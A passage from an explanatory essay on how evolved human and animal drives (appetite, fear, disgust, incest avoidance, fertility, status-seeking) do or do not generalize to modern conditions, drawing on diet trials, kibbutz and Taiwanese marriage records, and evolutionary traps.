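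- **Protein.** Participants ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets. If people eat until they have had enough protein, food with slightly less of it will lead them to eat more in total. The researchers calculate that this could explain at most about half of the difference.

The trial was not designed to separate these causes. Participants also spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured how much energy they burned, with a fixed menu for each diet. On those days, however, they ate almost the same amount on both diets, 2,651 and 2,627 kilocalories. The overeating therefore seems to depend on the particular menu or setting rather than on processing itself.

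Reanalyses of the same data found that people responded to calories more than the main result might suggest. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* reports that participants were sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (2025) attributes the lower intake on unprocessed food to "nutritional intelligence".

*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken and colleagues, 2025) reported a later trial, called UPDATE, that compared minimally processed and ultra-processed diets in people's homes. Under its protocol, *UPDATE trial*, 55 adults with overweight or obesity who already got at least half their energy from ultra-processed food were to eat each diet for eight weeks, with a four-week break between. Both diets followed the British government's guidance on healthy eating.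 Participants lost about 2 percent of their weight on minimally processed food and 1 percent on ultra-processed food, according to *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026). They also lost more body fat on the minimally processed diet, though *Ultra-processed food exposure and health outcomes* (2026) notes that this did not bring a broad advantage in blood tests and other signs of heart and metabolic health.

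Ultra-processed food doesn't inevitably make people gain weight, even when they can eat freely. The effect depends on its composition and on what they were eating before. Less processed food still had better results in both trials, which suggests that something besides the listed nutrients affects how much people eat. If the main reason is eating speed, people can overeat without mistaking anything for food. Fullness still accurately signals that food has arrived, but it comes late, and soft, dense food lets people take in more energy during the delay.

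### Snakes, guns and syringes

Guns did not exist when human fear evolved, so anyone who notices them especially quickly must have learned to, unless some feature of their shape attracts attention. Psychologists measure detection speed with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target in an array of pictures and press a key when they find it. Adults and children, including eight-month-old infants, detect threatening animals such as snakes, spiders and lions faster than harmless ones. Some psychologists took this as evidence for an inborn fear module that prioritizes ancient threats.

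In a direct comparison, adults found guns as efficiently as snakes, and both more efficiently than flowers, mushrooms and toasters. If people had an evolved advantage for detecting ancestral threats over modern ones, they should have found snakes faster. Other search experiments have given similar results for syringes. *Subcortical Facilitation of Behavioral Responses to Threat* (2017) states that people detect pictures of man-made threats quickly "under at least some circumstances". Experience seems to matter, because in a test of young children, who had encountered syringes but had little experience of knives as dangers, only the syringes attracted attention unusually fast.

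Later experiments gave mixed results. *Does Threat Have an Advantage After All?* (2019) first found that people detected snakes, an ancient threat, and guns, a modern one, faster than neutral objects. A second experiment used three objects in each category instead of one, and the advantage of threats disappeared. The paper concludes that particular objects are easy to find, perhaps because of their shape or what people have learned about them, but that threats in general are not. *Spider vs. guns* (2023) found that spiders attracted extra attention and guns did not, even though participants rated the guns as unpleasant. Only the gun pictures showed hands, which could have affected the result.

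Learning can probably give some modern dangers the same priority as snakes. It is unclear whether it does so for most modern dangers, and the early comparisons used too few kinds of object to settle the question. Reaction times also measure detection rather indirectly. *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?* (2019) puts visual processing at roughly 100 to 150 milliseconds, a key press in response to a snake picture at about 400, and a search for a snake among other pictures at nearly 1,000. Processes that follow visual processing can therefore affect reaction times. The review cites experiments suggesting that fearful people respond quickly to threatening animals mostly because they are ready to move, not because they see the animals sooner.

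Detecting a snake quickly is different from fearing it in proportion to the danger. In a large survey of mostly urban Swedes, 5.5 percent reported a fear of snakes that they considered unjustified and uncontrollable and that interfered with everyday life. Sweden has one native venomous snake, and its bite almost never kills anyone, according to *Preferential attentional engagement drives attentional bias to snakes*. For these people, the strength of their fear no longer has much to do with the danger.

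A possible explanation is that people learn some fears more readily than others. In a typical conditioning experiment, a participant repeatedly sees a picture just before a mild electric shock, until the picture alone produces a fear response. The researchers then show the picture repeatedly without the shock and measure how quickly the response fades. Psychologists once assumed that any picture would work equally well, but Martin Seligman argued that evolution had *prepared* people to learn certain associations faster, lose them more slowly and keep them even after someone explained that the danger was over. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* (2022) describes the support for this theory as "varying", even though the idea is over fifty years old, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

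If Seligman is right, people learn fears with an inborn bias about which ones to learn, and that bias would make outdated fears hard to correct. But a fear of snakes could also last simply because people who avoid snakes, like those who avoid dogs, rarely discover their mistake. People seem to learn to watch for new threats such as guns and syringes more easily than they learn to stop watching for snakes.

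### Clean flyswatters and sterilized cockroaches

Disgust helps people avoid disease, but nobody can see, smell or taste a virus, so people have to rely on things that tend to accompany infection, such as faeces, rotting meat and vermin. The psychologist Paul Rozin tested how people react to those things when they certainly carry no infection.

*Identity Selection and the Social Construction of Birthdays* recounts an experiment in which Rozin and colleagues stirred a jug of lemonade with a new, clean flyswatter. Most people then found the lemonade less appealing, although none of them thought the flyswatter carried disease. Chocolate shaped like dog faeces had a similar effect. *Examining disgust learning through category conditioning* (2025) mentions that people also avoided water that had held a sterilized cockroach. Rozin distinguished two principles behind such reactions. Under *contagion*,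 something disgusting spoils whatever it touches, and under *similarity*, whatever resembles something disgusting is disgusting too.

The chocolate shows a drive closely tied to perception, because its shape sets off disgust even in people who know it is chocolate. Water looks the same after someone has removed a cockroach from it, so people who are put off by it are responding to something fairly abstract, the water's history. Many animals may reject food that still smells of faeces, but people reject food even after the contaminant has been completely removed, according to *Evaluating the Presence of Disgust in Animals* (2024), and some are reluctant to wear a murderer's sweater.

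An idea of contamination lets people avoid water that looks clean but isn't, which must often have saved lives. In Rozin's experiments, the same idea led participants to reject food and drink that they had enough information to know was safe. This counts against any simple version of the claim that drives with abstract targets generalize better, because contamination is an abstract target and the response to it was still inaccurate.

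One suggestion for why the information doesn't help, discussed in the 2025 paper on disgust learning, is that people acquire disgust differently from most fears. On this account, someone who has learned that a tone predicts a shock can stop expecting the shock, but someone who has learned to find cockroaches disgusting dislikes the cockroaches themselves, and a promise that nothing bad will follow doesn't contradict that dislike. A more charitable explanation is that people are right to be wary of such promises. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* suggests that telling people an unfamiliar meat is free of disease may not overcome their disgust, since eating anything new carries some risk of infection. For most of human history, people also had no way to sterilize a cockroach or to know that someone else had done so.

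These misfires also did the participants very little harm, since they lost at most a glass of lemonade. The experiments used only harmless objects, so they could record false alarms but not failures to react to something dangerous, such as bacteria in clean-looking food. It is also uncertain how well disgust still protects people day to day. People who say they are easily disgusted are more likely to refuse to touch a cockroach, but *Disgust as an adaptive system for disease avoidance behaviour* found little data on whether they have better hygiene.

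### Thirst and drugs

Thirst, like sweet taste, responds to a fixed signal, but its sensors sit in parts of the brain that lack the usual barrier between blood and brain tissue, so they can measure how concentrated the blood is. *TMEM63B channel is the osmosensor required for thirst drive of interoceptive neurons* (2024) identified one such sensor in mice. Mice without it in their thirst cells drank too little when their blood became too concentrated, and drank normally again when researchers restored it.

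Manufacturers can make a drink that imitates the taste of sugar, but it is much harder to make one that satisfies thirst while leaving the blood concentrated. *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* explains that brain cells that promote thirst also respond to signals from the mouth, which is why drinking can relieve thirst so quickly and why cooling the mouth helps. These signals provide only an early estimate of water intake, so if no water follows, the blood stays concentrated and thirst should return. Researchers have had to intervene in the brain to bypass the blood sensors altogether. In experiments described in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, shining light on thirst cells made mice start drinking immediately.

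Addictive drugs act on the brain without any such laboratory equipment. In *Drugs of abuse hijack a mesolimbic pathway that processes homeostatic need*, Tan, Browne and colleagues (2024) recorded the activity of single cells in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Drugs increased activity in groups of cells that overlap with those responding to natural rewards, and they disrupted the cells' responses to those rewards. A drug user gets the reward without tasting, digesting or absorbing anything that resembles food or water, which bypasses all the checks that normally come before it.

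Food falls between thirst and drugs. It acts on some of the same dopamine pathways as drugs do, but how rewarding it is depends on its sensory qualities and on the eater's physical state, so a fourth slice of cake is usually less appealing than the first. *Pavlovian conditioning and cross-sensitization studies raise challenges* emphasizes these influences in arguing against treating overeating as an addiction.

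These cases fit the prediction that a fixed signal causes problems only where someone can easily produce it without the target. They also suggest that signals are harder to fake when they are closely tied to the need itself. Blood concentration is almost the same thing as the need for water, while sweetness is only an indirect sign of energy.

### From two weeks to a lifetime

Most of these experiments were short. A visual search takes about a second, and the mice chose between sugar and sweetener for two days. Controlled trials of ultra-processed food have lasted between two days and eight weeks. But the drives operate for decades, so it is hard to know which short-term results would last.

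Simple extrapolation from Hall and colleagues' trial could be misleading. Someone who kept gaining 0.9 kg every two weeks would put on more than 23 kg in a year. Yet the participants had stable weights when they arrived, and their blood tests suggest that they were already used to eating a lot of ultra-processed food. Something in their ordinary lives must have stopped them from gaining at that rate. The effect was also fading during the trial. Daily intake fell by about 25 kilocalories each day on the ultra-processed diet, compared with 8 on the unprocessed diet. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap would have closed about five weeks after people started on the diets. There is no particular reason to expect that, though, and participants still ate 459 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet in the final week. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* (2026) likewise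 advises caution in predicting long-term weight from this trial.

A laboratory also removes many of the influences that shape a drive over a lifetime. Hall and colleagues' participants got their meals free, but in a shop the ingredients for 2,000 kilocalories a day would have cost $106 a week for the ultra-processed diet and $151 for the unprocessed one. In the laboratory, they had no family to cook for and no friends to approve of what they ate. Rozin's participants could refuse a drink without going thirsty. In real life, people can also change the conditions that trigger a troublesome drive, for instance by not keeping biscuits in the house.

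Short experiments are least informative about drives whose effects take years to appear. A psychologist can measure whether people work harder for praise during a single session, but can't randomly assign them to marry, have children or gain a reputation and then follow them for decades.

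## Marriage, birth and status records

Public records can cover situations that psychologists could not create in an experiment. Until the middle of the twentieth century, many Taiwanese families raised future spouses together in one house, and officials recorded the births and divorces that followed for thousands of these couples. But nobody assigned the people in such records to their circumstances at random, so there is nearly always a rival explanation to consider.

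### Growing up with a future husband

Children of close relatives are more likely than others to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so selection should have favoured people who avoided sex with their siblings. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that children who grow up in close contact later feel an aversion to sex with each other, whether or not they are related. Sigmund Freud believed that people's first sexual wishes are incestuous and that only a taboo holds them back. Evidence from ordinary families can't show which explanation is right, because brothers and sisters grow up together and also learn the taboo.

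Chinese custom provided a better test. In a *major* marriage, the bride and groom usually met on their wedding day. In a *minor* marriage, the groom's parents had taken in a girl years earlier, often as a baby whom his mother nursed, and raised her to be his wife. In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, the anthropologist Arthur Wolf draws on more than 20,000 marriages that he reconstructed from household registers begun by Taiwan's Japanese colonial government in 1905. Women who had joined their future husband's family at an early age had 40 percent lower fertility than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. Wolf also asked relatives and neighbours about the private lives of 551 women. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have affairs.

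The differences are smaller when girls who arrived later are included, as one would expect if childhood contact matters. Shor and Simchai (2009) report in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* that, across all the marriages in an earlier and smaller set of Wolf's data, major marriages produced 25 percent more children than minor ones. Birth rates also rose with the woman's age at arrival, from 185 births per 1,000 years of marriage for those who arrived before their first birthday to 229 for those who arrived at three and 265 for those who arrived at ten. Wolf concludes that living together from any age before ten reduces attraction, and that the effect is strongest before three.

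The husband's age mattered much less. When the wife had arrived as a baby, fertility was roughly level as long as the boy was under eight at the time. It was higher when he was eight, perhaps because a schoolboy doesn't play much with an infant, but it fell again at larger age gaps, where there were few cases. Some parents had adopted a girl before they had a son, so the husband was the baby and the wife the older child. These marriages had almost as few births as those in which the wife was the baby, 193 per 1,000 years compared with 180. Wolf infers that the sexes are equally sensitive and that the younger partner's age matters.

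It is unclear what exactly reduces the attraction. Wolf discusses three proposals:

- **Nursing.** Hill Gates suggests that children who nursed from the same woman smell alike, and that people avoid partners who smell like relatives. This would explain why the first two years matter so much, but not why a girl who arrived at five was affected at all.
- **Play.** Eleanor Maccoby points out that from about the third year children increasingly play with their own sex, so a boy and girl who meet later spend less time together. That fits the pattern by age without explaining why playing together should reduce desire.
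- **Attachment.** Wolf's own view is that a small child becomes attached to an older one, who responds by looking after her. He thinks attachment and sexual avoidance evolved together, since the bonds that keep relatives close would otherwise lead to inbreeding.

On any of these accounts, the trigger is something simple, such as a smell or a habit of care, and doesn't depend on any concept of kinship. In Taiwan it misfired by putting people off partners who weren't their relatives.

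But minor marriages had other disadvantages. *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) lists several from earlier critics. Families often treated the adopted girls harshly while favouring their sons, and neighbours looked down on the marriages. Low prestige would have affected a woman who arrived at nine as much as one who arrived at birth, so it doesn't explain why the figures vary with age at arrival. Harsh treatment might, because a girl who arrived earlier endured more of it.

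The anthropologist Dwight Read objects that families brought up the pair as brother and sister, and told them otherwise only around the time they were to consummate the marriage. If so, the couple grew up under the usual taboo and then had to break it. Wolf describes the girls as growing up as daughters-in-law, which suggests that the plan was less secret, though practice may have varied. The disagreement matters because Taiwan is supposed to be the case in which social reinforcement favoured the match, and on Read's account it did so only once the pair were told.

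Family pressure got these couples to marry, and they had more than four children on average, but fewer than couples who had met as adults. The reluctance was probably not the wife's alone, since Wolf doubts that women with so little power could have resisted husbands who wanted them. Other people's approval seems to have changed what the couples did more than what they felt.

Justine McCabe found a similar pattern in a smaller study of marriages in one Lebanese village during the 1970s. Couples in which the man married his father's brother's daughter, with whom he had often grown up, had 23 percent fewer children than other couples and divorced four times as often. These couples were cousins by blood, though, so inbreeding might account for some of the difference in births.

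### The kibbutz dispute

The other famous evidence comes from the kibbutzim, Israel's collective farming communities. Until about the 1980s, most raised children in same-age groups that slept, ate and bathed together in a children's house. The children saw their parents for a few hours each afternoon. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people raised this way and found only 14 between members of the same group. None of those 14 couples had been together throughout their first six years, so Shepher concluded that contact up to the age of six prevents attraction.

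The evidence for the age limit comes from very few people. Luo (2011) observes in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* that eight of the 14 couples came together only after the age of six, but 12 did so only after the age of three. By Shepher's reasoning, the first three years could just as well be the decisive ones.

The 14 marriages within the small groups may not be surprisingly few. Shepher calculated that chance would put about 4 percent of marriages within these groups, and he found half a percent. But John Hartung reanalysed the data in 1985, taking account of how many other partners were available, and found that the observed rate was close to the expected one. Most kibbutz members left for military service after school and met many other people before they married. Marriage is also a poor measure of attraction, since people don't marry everyone they desire.

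Shor and Simchai therefore interviewed 60 adults from 22 kibbutzim who had been with their group from birth until at least the age of six. A third reported strong attraction to at least one member of the group, and another fifth reported moderate attraction. Most of the rest had been indifferent. One woman said sex with her peers was "simply something that did not cross my mind". Only two people, both women, described anything like aversion.

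Only three of the 60 had had consensual intercourse with someone from their group. Half said they hadn't wanted to damage the group, and others spoke of the boys' immaturity or the kibbutz's disapproval. One woman said it had felt as if sex with a classmate would produce disabled children, a fear she must have picked up from the society around her. Shor and Simchai think people in small, close groups they can't leave avoid romance with each other because a failed affair would be so disruptive.

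Critics objected that interviewees may overstate their attraction to please an interviewer. Shor and Simchai replied that they hid their hypothesis, and that people had more reason to conceal such feelings than to invent them. Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell argued that many of the interviewees grew up when kibbutz children were starting to sleep at home, which would have weakened any effect of living together. In *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012), Shor and Simchai answered that they had excluded anyone who slept at home before the age of six. That addresses the complaint about their sample, but the study still had no comparison group, as Shor later acknowledged, so nobody can tell whether these people found their peers less attractive than they would have found strangers.

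A survey by Lieberman and Lobel, published in 2012, seemed to contradict the interviews. Its 49 participants rated their reactions to the idea of kissing or having sex with each opposite-sex member of their group, on a scale from −10 (strong aversion) to 10 (strong attraction). The men's averages in the two samples were about −2 and −1.4, and their ratings were lower for peers they had lived with longer. The women's ratings rose with time spent together, the opposite of what Westermarck's hypothesis implies.

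The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because they scored attraction differently. Suppose a man rates one woman from his group at 6 and five others at −4. His average is −2.3, so Lieberman and Lobel's method would class him as mildly averse, but Shor and Simchai would class him as attracted. Lieberman and Lobel also asked about present feelings, while Shor and Simchai asked mostly about adolescence.

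Shor lists five earlier researchers who found that kibbutz adults or the group itself discouraged sexual relationships within the group. Shepher's supporters have often claimed that adults approved of marriages within the group, but Shor traces this claim to one parent's joking remark. The kibbutz is therefore a worse test than Taiwan, because social pressure and childhood contact would both have discouraged these relationships. Shor accepts that the Taiwanese and Lebanese marriages show reduced attraction without a social prohibition, though he suggests that habituation could be responsible. Overall, the studies give good reason to believe that growing up together weakens attraction, but little reason to believe that it usually produces disgust.

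Kibbutz siblings are harder for Westermarck's theory to explain. They saw much less of each other than of their peers, yet Lieberman and Lobel's participants judged sex between siblings far more severely than sex between classmates. The average ratings were 3.8 for siblings and 8.9 for classmates, on a scale where 10 meant least wrong. The incest taboo is the obvious explanation, although siblings might also have had some cue that peers lacked.

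### How people recognize siblings

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, looked for such cues among more than 600 people with ordinary family histories. They proposed that the brain estimates how closely related each familiar person is from time spent living together and, in older siblings, from having seen their mother care for the newborn. This estimate would then affect both generosity and sexual aversion toward that person.

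The results fit this well. Among people who had not seen their mother care for a sibling, those who had lived with that sibling longer helped them more and felt more disgust at the thought of sex with them. The length of time made no difference among people who had seen this care. Older siblings' generosity had a correlation of 0.32 with having seen the care (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), which fell to 0.22 when the researchers allowed for time spent together. Its correlation with time spent together was 0.24, which fell to 0.04 when they allowed for having seen the care.

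Time spent together usually predicted people's feelings toward a sibling better than their beliefs about genetic relatedness did, even among people who knew the sibling was adopted or a stepsibling.

Learning can't easily correct this kind of error. Lieberman and colleagues point out that a child could not discover from experience which cues indicate kinship, because checking a cue would require already knowing who the relatives were. So although children learn *whom* to treat as a sibling, the rule they use must be largely inborn. The error also produces no useful feedback, because a man who feels no desire for his adoptive sister never finds out that their children would have been healthy.

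These were correlations, and some groups were small, with only 47 people contributing to one of the results on moral attitudes. Other studies have found less consistent results. Luo surveyed Chinese students with one opposite-sex sibling and asked how they would react to a story about sibling incest. In a group of men who mostly had older sisters, those with an age gap under three years gave more averse answers (9.9 compared with 7.2, out of a possible 14), but women and older brothers showed no such difference. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found an effect of living with a same-sex sibling but not with an opposite-sex one, the reverse of Lieberman and colleagues' result for moral attitudes. The study had too little data to explore why. The mother's care and time spent together are plausible cues, but their exact effects remain uncertain.

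Sibling avoidance still seems to work in most industrial families, since parents raise their own children together. The theory predicts this for a drive with a simple trigger, as long as nothing separates the trigger from the target.

The trigger may also be so crude partly because its mistakes usually did little harm. Our ancestors met perhaps a few dozen potential mates in a lifetime, according to *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* (Goetz, Pillsworth and colleagues, 2019). Someone who wrongly ruled out a playmate would usually have had other options, whereas having children with a sibling could be very harmful. In Taiwan the mistake did more harm because the family had chosen that playmate as the only spouse.

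### Wanting sex, wanting children and raising them

The effect of minor marriage on fertility looks small beside the later fall in Taiwan's birth rate. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she went through life at the current birth rate for each age. In Taiwan it was 7 in the early 1950s, fell to 2.1 in 1984 and has been around 1 for much of this century, according to Hsueh's *A Profile of the Taiwanese Family*. Reluctant couples in minor marriages, who had grown up as brother and sister or nearly so, had about four times as many children as women in Taiwan have now.

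Wanting sex, wanting children and caring for existing children are different motives, and modern conditions affect each one differently, so this pattern should not be treated as the failure of a single drive to reproduce.

Modern technology has separated sex from conception and changed what triggers sexual interest. Goetz and colleagues note that a dating app can show someone hundreds of faces in a few days, many of people they will never meet. The app provides plenty of visual cues but no scent, and less of the gossip people once used to judge a partner. People can therefore spend a lot of time pursuing mates without finding one, let alone having a child.

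A wish for children is less closely tied to any fixed trigger. Before people have a child, they have no baby to look at or hold, so the wish depends on imagining one and on what others say about parenthood. Our ancestors also needed this wish less. Goetz and colleagues remark that ancestral 20-year-olds were already experienced parents. If sex usually led to babies and parents loved the babies they had, a moderate wish for children beforehand might have added few births. Now that people can choose whether to have children, births depend much more on that wish.

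The drive to care for existing children has generalized better to modern conditions. The child's presence triggers it, and parents can quickly tell whether the child is hungry or ill. Swedish records suggest that this care still benefits descendants. In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson reported on 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. People with fewer children had descendants who did better socially and economically across four generations, and the advantage was greatest in families that were already well off.

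In the Swedish families, neither having few children nor having a high social position led to more descendants in the long run, and the number of children a person had strongly predicted how many later descendants they would have. This contradicted some evolutionary theorists' argument that small families might be a good reproductive strategy, because parents who concentrate their resources on two children could end up with more great-grandchildren than parents who spread them over five. Limiting family size helped the children who were born, but it did not increase the parents' fitness.

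One country's records can't show that this holds everywhere, and small families probably differed from large ones in other ways too. The study also compared people by family size, not by the strength of their desires, so it doesn't show whether people with a stronger sex drive still have more descendants. It does show that parents can succeed in caring for their children while fertility falls. Parental care may even contribute to the fall, if parents think they couldn't give each child enough in a large family.

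Another explanation is social reinforcement. Lesley Newson and colleagues proposed in 2005 that birth rates fall when relatives make up a smaller share of the people someone talks to. Relatives have an evolutionary interest in each other's children that friends and colleagues lack. A woman who socializes mostly with kin will hear a lot of encouragement to have a baby and will encourage others in the same way. If she moves to a city and spends her days with colleagues, she will hear less of it, and over time the group's norms will change.

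In later role-play experiments, Newson's team found that people gave advice more favourable to having children when playing a relative than when playing a friend. They also built a model in which this small difference gradually shifted a population's norms as contact with kin declined. These results are close to the prediction that approval improves a drive's function only when the people giving it care about the target. However, giving advice in a role-play differs greatly from deciding to have a child. People who moved away from their kin also tended to gain schooling, wages and access to contraception, any of which could have lowered births without changing anyone's advice.

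Economists have looked mostly at incomes and costs. In a 2025 review of rich countries, Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine concluded that short-term changes in incomes and costs can't explain such a widespread decline in births. They think adults broadly give parenthood a lower priority than they used to, because of a mix of changing norms, opportunities and constraints. This describes the change better than an explanation based on childcare prices, but it leaves open why priorities changed. Newson's hypothesis could be part of the answer, and so could the appeal of careers and leisure that earlier generations did not have.

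Researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing people with similar incomes, schooling and housing who differ in how much they see their relatives. If kin contact matters for the reason Newson gives, people who see their relatives more should want more children even when those relatives provide no money or childcare. If practical help matters instead, contact without help should make little difference. If neither matters, that would point towards other things that now compete for people's time.

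### Why people seek status in new forms

The wish for esteem doesn't seem to have declined generally under modern conditions. Eli Tyre argues that people respond to praise and plan for decades to win prestige, in careers that didn't exist among foragers. They also seek reputations on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. Tyre concludes that evolution must have found a way to connect human planning to a learned concept of status.

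Tyre has since clarified that this was meant to show only that evolution made at least one abstract concept a lasting goal, not that it succeeded in making people pursue fitness. Such a goal would be a notable exception to Alex Turner's argument that genes can't directly address learned concepts.

Steven Byrnes thinks no exception is needed. In his model, people have an inborn *approval reward* that makes them feel good when someone has a positive feeling while thinking about or dealing with them, and bad when the feeling is negative. Its strength depends on who that person is. Approval from a friend or an idol matters a great deal, while approval from someone who seems unimportant hardly matters. Disapproval from an enemy may not hurt at all.

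A boy notices that certain classmates' faces light up when he tells a joke, and he learns to tell more jokes. Later he learns that imagining their reaction gives him a weaker version of the same reward. Once imagined approval is rewarding, he can work towards the admiration of people he has never met, such as those on a forum. Byrnes thinks the process has to start with people who are physically present, and that the reward then spreads to situations with a similar meaning.

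Byrnes argues that a person can seek status without ever forming a concept of it. In Byrnes's example, someone wants to sit at the popular table at lunch and dreams of being a film star at dinner. An observer would call both of these status-seeking, but the person may see no connection between them. Each plan appeals because a much older part of the brain responds favourably to the imagined result. Tyre replies that people seek prestige so consistently, across such different circumstances, that an implicit concept of status explains this better than a set of separate wishes. Byrnes accepts the consistency but attributes it to the shared source of reward.

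Byrnes's version also explains why people are selective about whom they copy. Thirteen-year-olds copy the habits of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds, although forty-year-olds generally have more money and authority. This fits a desire for approval from people they admire better than a desire for high standing in society as a whole.

But his model has gaps. It depends on groups of nerve cells that nobody has identified. One reader asked how it explains why people punish harmless rule-breaking, such as wearing the wrong clothes. Punishment can win approval once everyone understands it as a sign of loyalty to the rule, but that doesn't explain how the practice started. Byrnes suggests that people first punished those who directly made their lives worse, and that onlookers learned to read anger as a sign of what someone values. This is plausible, but he hasn't worked out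 every step.

According to a third account, which Jacob Cannell favours, status is mainly a way to gain influence over the future. Money, allies and a good name are useful for almost any purpose, so any capable learner would learn to seek them. People would then need no special drive for status, and status-seeking would generalize because status has remained useful.

Tyre concedes that "status" may just be our name for whatever people turned out to pursue. If so, any of these accounts might be explaining something that is partly an illusion. One critic of Tyre's argument notes that grooming is a mark of rank in some other primates, but learning this makes nobody want more grooming. People evidently pursue only the human version of status, not status in general. Another critic complains that the idea that people seek status fits every outcome, since it can explain a man staying late at work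 as seeking promotion or going out with friends instead as seeking popularity.

The complaint goes a little too far, because the idea does rule something out: most possible actions would gain a person no respect. But the idea needs a measure that doesn't depend on the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Researchers could have one group rate how much various acts would raise a person's standing, as Buss and colleagues did, and then see whether other people choose those acts when pay, enjoyment and usefulness are equal. They could also measure whether admired people receive more help and deference. Without such a measure, we can't tell whether a drive still reaches its target or we have redefined the target.

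The accounts of Tyre, Byrnes and Cannell make different predictions where approval, standing and usefulness come apart:

| Situation | If people want status itself | If people want approval | If status is only a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dying mentor gives private praise that nobody else will hear | Little appeal | Strong appeal | Little appeal |
| Someone could gain high standing among people they find unimportant | Strong appeal | Little appeal | Appeal only if those people are useful |
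| A computer companion flatters a user who knows that this brings no standing | Appeal should fade | Much of the appeal could remain | Appeal should fade |
| A person imagines two very different kinds of success | The same learned concept is active both times | The same reward response is enough | Both are attractive only for what they would lead to |

We can't tell from existing evidence whether the social media users who posted sooner when likes came faster wanted standing, approval or the practical benefits of an audience. Everyday experience seems to favour approval, since many people would treasure the mentor's praise. Powerful people who surround themselves with flatterers also fit Byrnes's model, because flattery feels like approval even though they can't learn from it what others really think. But these are anecdotes, and a person could both want approval and have learned that status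 is useful.

If Byrnes is right, the desire for esteem has generalized to modern conditions partly because it is triggered by the good opinion of other people, who live in those conditions too. Status-seeking may also seem to generalize well partly because people built institutions to suit it. Schools, armies and companies give out ranks and titles because these motivate people.

A drive for approval should misfire if people can feel admired when no one admires them. Until recently this was difficult, except for those rich or powerful enough to attract flatterers. Byrnes mentions that everyone might become addicted to flattering digital friends. A good test of how well the drive generalizes would be whether people with such companions put less effort into earning other people's respect.

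## Other species and simulated evolution

Industrial life changed people's food, families, work and medicine at roughly the same time, which makes it hard to tell why one human drive generalized and another didn't. Other species provide more comparisons, because many have encountered plastic, roads and imported predators in the last few centuries, and some have coped far better than others. In computer simulations, researchers can also let drives evolve, change one condition and run the whole history again.

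### Evolutionary traps

An animal is in an *evolutionary trap* when a change in its environment makes a once-useful response lead to a bad choice. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* gives the example of seabirds, many of which look for food by following the smell of dimethyl sulfide. Plastic in the sea gives off the same chemical, so the birds eat it and get no food, much as people who drink diet cola taste sweetness but get almost no calories.

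Gannets fall into a different trap. They learn that fishing boats discard unwanted fish and that following a boat gets them a meal with little flying, but the discarded fish are poor food and unsuitable for chicks. The trigger is the boat, which adults have learned to associate with food, so a gannet that couldn't learn would be safe from the trap. The discarded fish are closer to ordinary cola than to diet cola, because they are real food with a problem the eater can't detect at the time.

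Researchers have also built traps on purpose. In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen offered nesting birds model eggs with exaggerated features, and an oystercatcher would try to sit on a giant egg rather than its own. No oystercatcher had ever laid an egg that large, so a preference for bigger eggs had never harmed the birds that had it. The model eggs were among the original supernormal stimuli, the category in which Cofnas puts refined sugar.

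Some birds have to distinguish their own eggs from those of brood parasites, which lay in other birds' nests. They can be much fussier than oystercatchers, and may respond to small details of size or shell pattern. Both kinds of bird judge eggs by appearance, so the tie to perception is equally close. But accepting a parasite's egg means raising another bird's chick, while a preference for large eggs used to be harmless. This favours the rival explanation from signal detection, that drives misfire where mistakes used to do little harm.

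A species' past also affects how it responds to new predators. According to *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, prey are more likely to flee from an unfamiliar predator if they evolved among many kinds of predator, if those predators were very dangerous, and if they lost little by fleeing from harmless animals. Resemblance to a familiar predator also helps. Australian bush rats, for example, react more strongly to a new predator when it is closely related to one they know. Animals that evolved on islands without predators often ignore signs of predators.

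The bush rats show that a drive with a concrete trigger can work well in new conditions if the new trigger resembles the old one. Their behavior can be explained without assuming that they have an abstract concept of danger. Some human drives may also have generalized because of such a resemblance, so it matters how different the modern trigger is from the ancestral one.

Animals can also make the opposite mistake and avoid something useful, such as restored habitat or an edible new food. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* covers these undervalued resources as well as traps, and distinguishes severe traps from moderate ones. An animal can approach, ignore, or avoid what it encounters, so ignoring a danger is a milder mistake than approaching it.

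### Why animals often fail to learn their way out

Almost all animals can learn, but *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* argues that the usual mistakes in these traps are hard to correct by learning. To escape, an animal has to notice a cue, respond to it, experience the result and then change its behaviour, and each step can fail.

Some animals don't perceive a relevant cue. Fathead minnows in cloudy water, for example, can't see new predators well enough to learn about them. Other animals perceive a cue but ignore it because it was irrelevant in the past. Where warm winters didn't predict early springs, some species evolved to time their breeding by day length, and they ignore a warm winter even if it now predicts an early spring.

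An animal may get no chance to correct its first response to something new. One that eats a large, poisonous cane toad may not survive to avoid the next. In some species that don't look after their young, an animal chooses where to lay eggs only once in its life. An animal that avoids the new thing doesn't find out whether it is safe, just as a person who avoids every dog doesn't find out which dogs are friendly. Species that have lived among many poisonous prey should be especially reluctant to try a harmless newcomer, because trying new prey used to be dangerous.

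An animal that responds and survives may still never learn the outcome. A frog often leaves the pond after laying her eggs, so if a warmer climate dries out the pond and kills the tadpoles, she doesn't see it and has no reason to choose a deeper pond the next year. A car, by contrast, can arrive so soon after an animal perceives it that the animal has no time to respond or learn.

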